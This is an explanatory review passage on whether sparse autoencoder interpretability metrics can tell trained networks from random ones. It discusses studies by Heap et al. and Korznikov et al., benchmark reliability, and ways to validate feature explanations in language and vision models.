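Adebayo and colleagues asked whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned, and the same question applies to sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. As a control, they gave a trained model random numbers in place of each token (a word or piece of a word), drawn afresh each time the token appeared.

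To score a feature, one language model read passages that activated it and wrote a description. A model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were ones that activated the feature. In the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller models.

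The features themselves differed, with those from random networks usually responding to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but not in random ones, which suggests that features in the later layers of trained networks were more abstract.

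A simple calculation shows how random networks can have interpretable features. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and $D$ holds their directions. A layer that multiplies the input by random weights $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)\,z,$$

which contains the same sparse features in new directions. A sparse autoencoder can therefore recover words that were already distinct in the input. Experiments with small artificial networks suggested that random layers with ReLUs may even make their input sparser, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

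In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters attributed the similar scores to the way researchers evaluate features. It is easy to describe a feature that responds only to the word "nature" and to predict when it will be active. They also pointed out that the AI company Anthropic had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023. The company found many single-token features and others that nobody could interpret, and concluded that training creates a richer structure than the text alone does.

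Heap and colleagues largely agree. They first called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but later retitled it to criticize the metrics instead. They claim only that a high average score cannot show that sparse autoencoders have found what a trained network learned, not that the autoencoders miss it.

### Randomizing the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the features, while the fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others,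 TopK found 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

They then compared a fully trained autoencoder with restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B, a language model. The table shows results for one autoencoder design in the model's twelfth layer. Reconstruction is the share of variation explained. The concept test uses the single best feature to classify text, for example by topic, and random guessing would score 0.50. In the editing test, the goal is to change one fact about a subject, such as Paris's country, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

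| Version of the autoencoder | Reconstruction | Concept test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random feature directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On an automatic test of feature descriptions, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one whose directions had to stay near their starting points scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that because the restricted versions match the fully trained one, current tests cannot confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

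Saying the restricted versions "match" full training overstates the results. The paper's main comparison uses whichever restricted version did best on each test, but no single version matched full training on all of them. Across the models and layers studied, full training did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, in 21 on the concept test and in 20 on the editing test.

The most successful restricted version is also only partly random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so training can turn them by up to 37 degrees. A direction at this limit has the form $0.8u + 0.6v$, where $u$ is the starting direction and training can choose $v$. Still, tightening the limit to 0.95, or about 18 degrees, lowered the concept score only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. Scores on these tests therefore seem to depend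 on much besides finding the right directions.

Part of the problem may be that the tests are imprecise. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the standard autoencoder tests for language models and advises against using two of them. The others vary more between repeated runs, and are worse at telling good autoencoders from bad ones, than researchers had assumed.

There is much less evidence of this kind for images. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with completely random ones on four layers of CLIP, using photographs that activated each feature to different degrees. Some trained features in the third and ninth layers had a clearer theme, but many in the fifth and seventh were ambiguous, and the difference from the random ones was not always sharp. They judged the photographs by eye, without scores, so nobody can yet say how much of the apparent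 meaning of vision features comes from training the autoencoder.

### Treating explanations as hypotheses

Sharkey and colleagues divide understanding a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. They count top-activating examples, saliency methods and synthetic images as ways of describing what activates a part, and treat the resulting explanations as hypotheses until researchers have thoroughly validated them. If a description fails the check, the description or the division into parts may be wrong. They also recommend explaining what a part does to the rest of the network, not just what activates it.

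Reservations about sparse autoencoders make this checking more important. Their reconstructions leave out information that the network uses. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder, and researchers still have no satisfactory definition of a feature.

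Some vision studies do test how features affect a model's output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traced the most influential features from layer to layer. In a standard vision transformer, these features accounted for 94% of the class score, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 61% for neurons chosen in the same way and 30% for random features.

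Flovik found a feature that responded most strongly to photographs of church towers and tall petrol pumps, and called it the "tower feature". He then edited the network's last layer to weaken the feature's influence. Accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, perhaps because the network can also recognize churches by other features, such as stained glass. The photographs alone could not have revealed this difference. The edit does not confirm that "tower" is the right name, but one could test the name by checking whether the feature responds to other towers, such as lighthouses.
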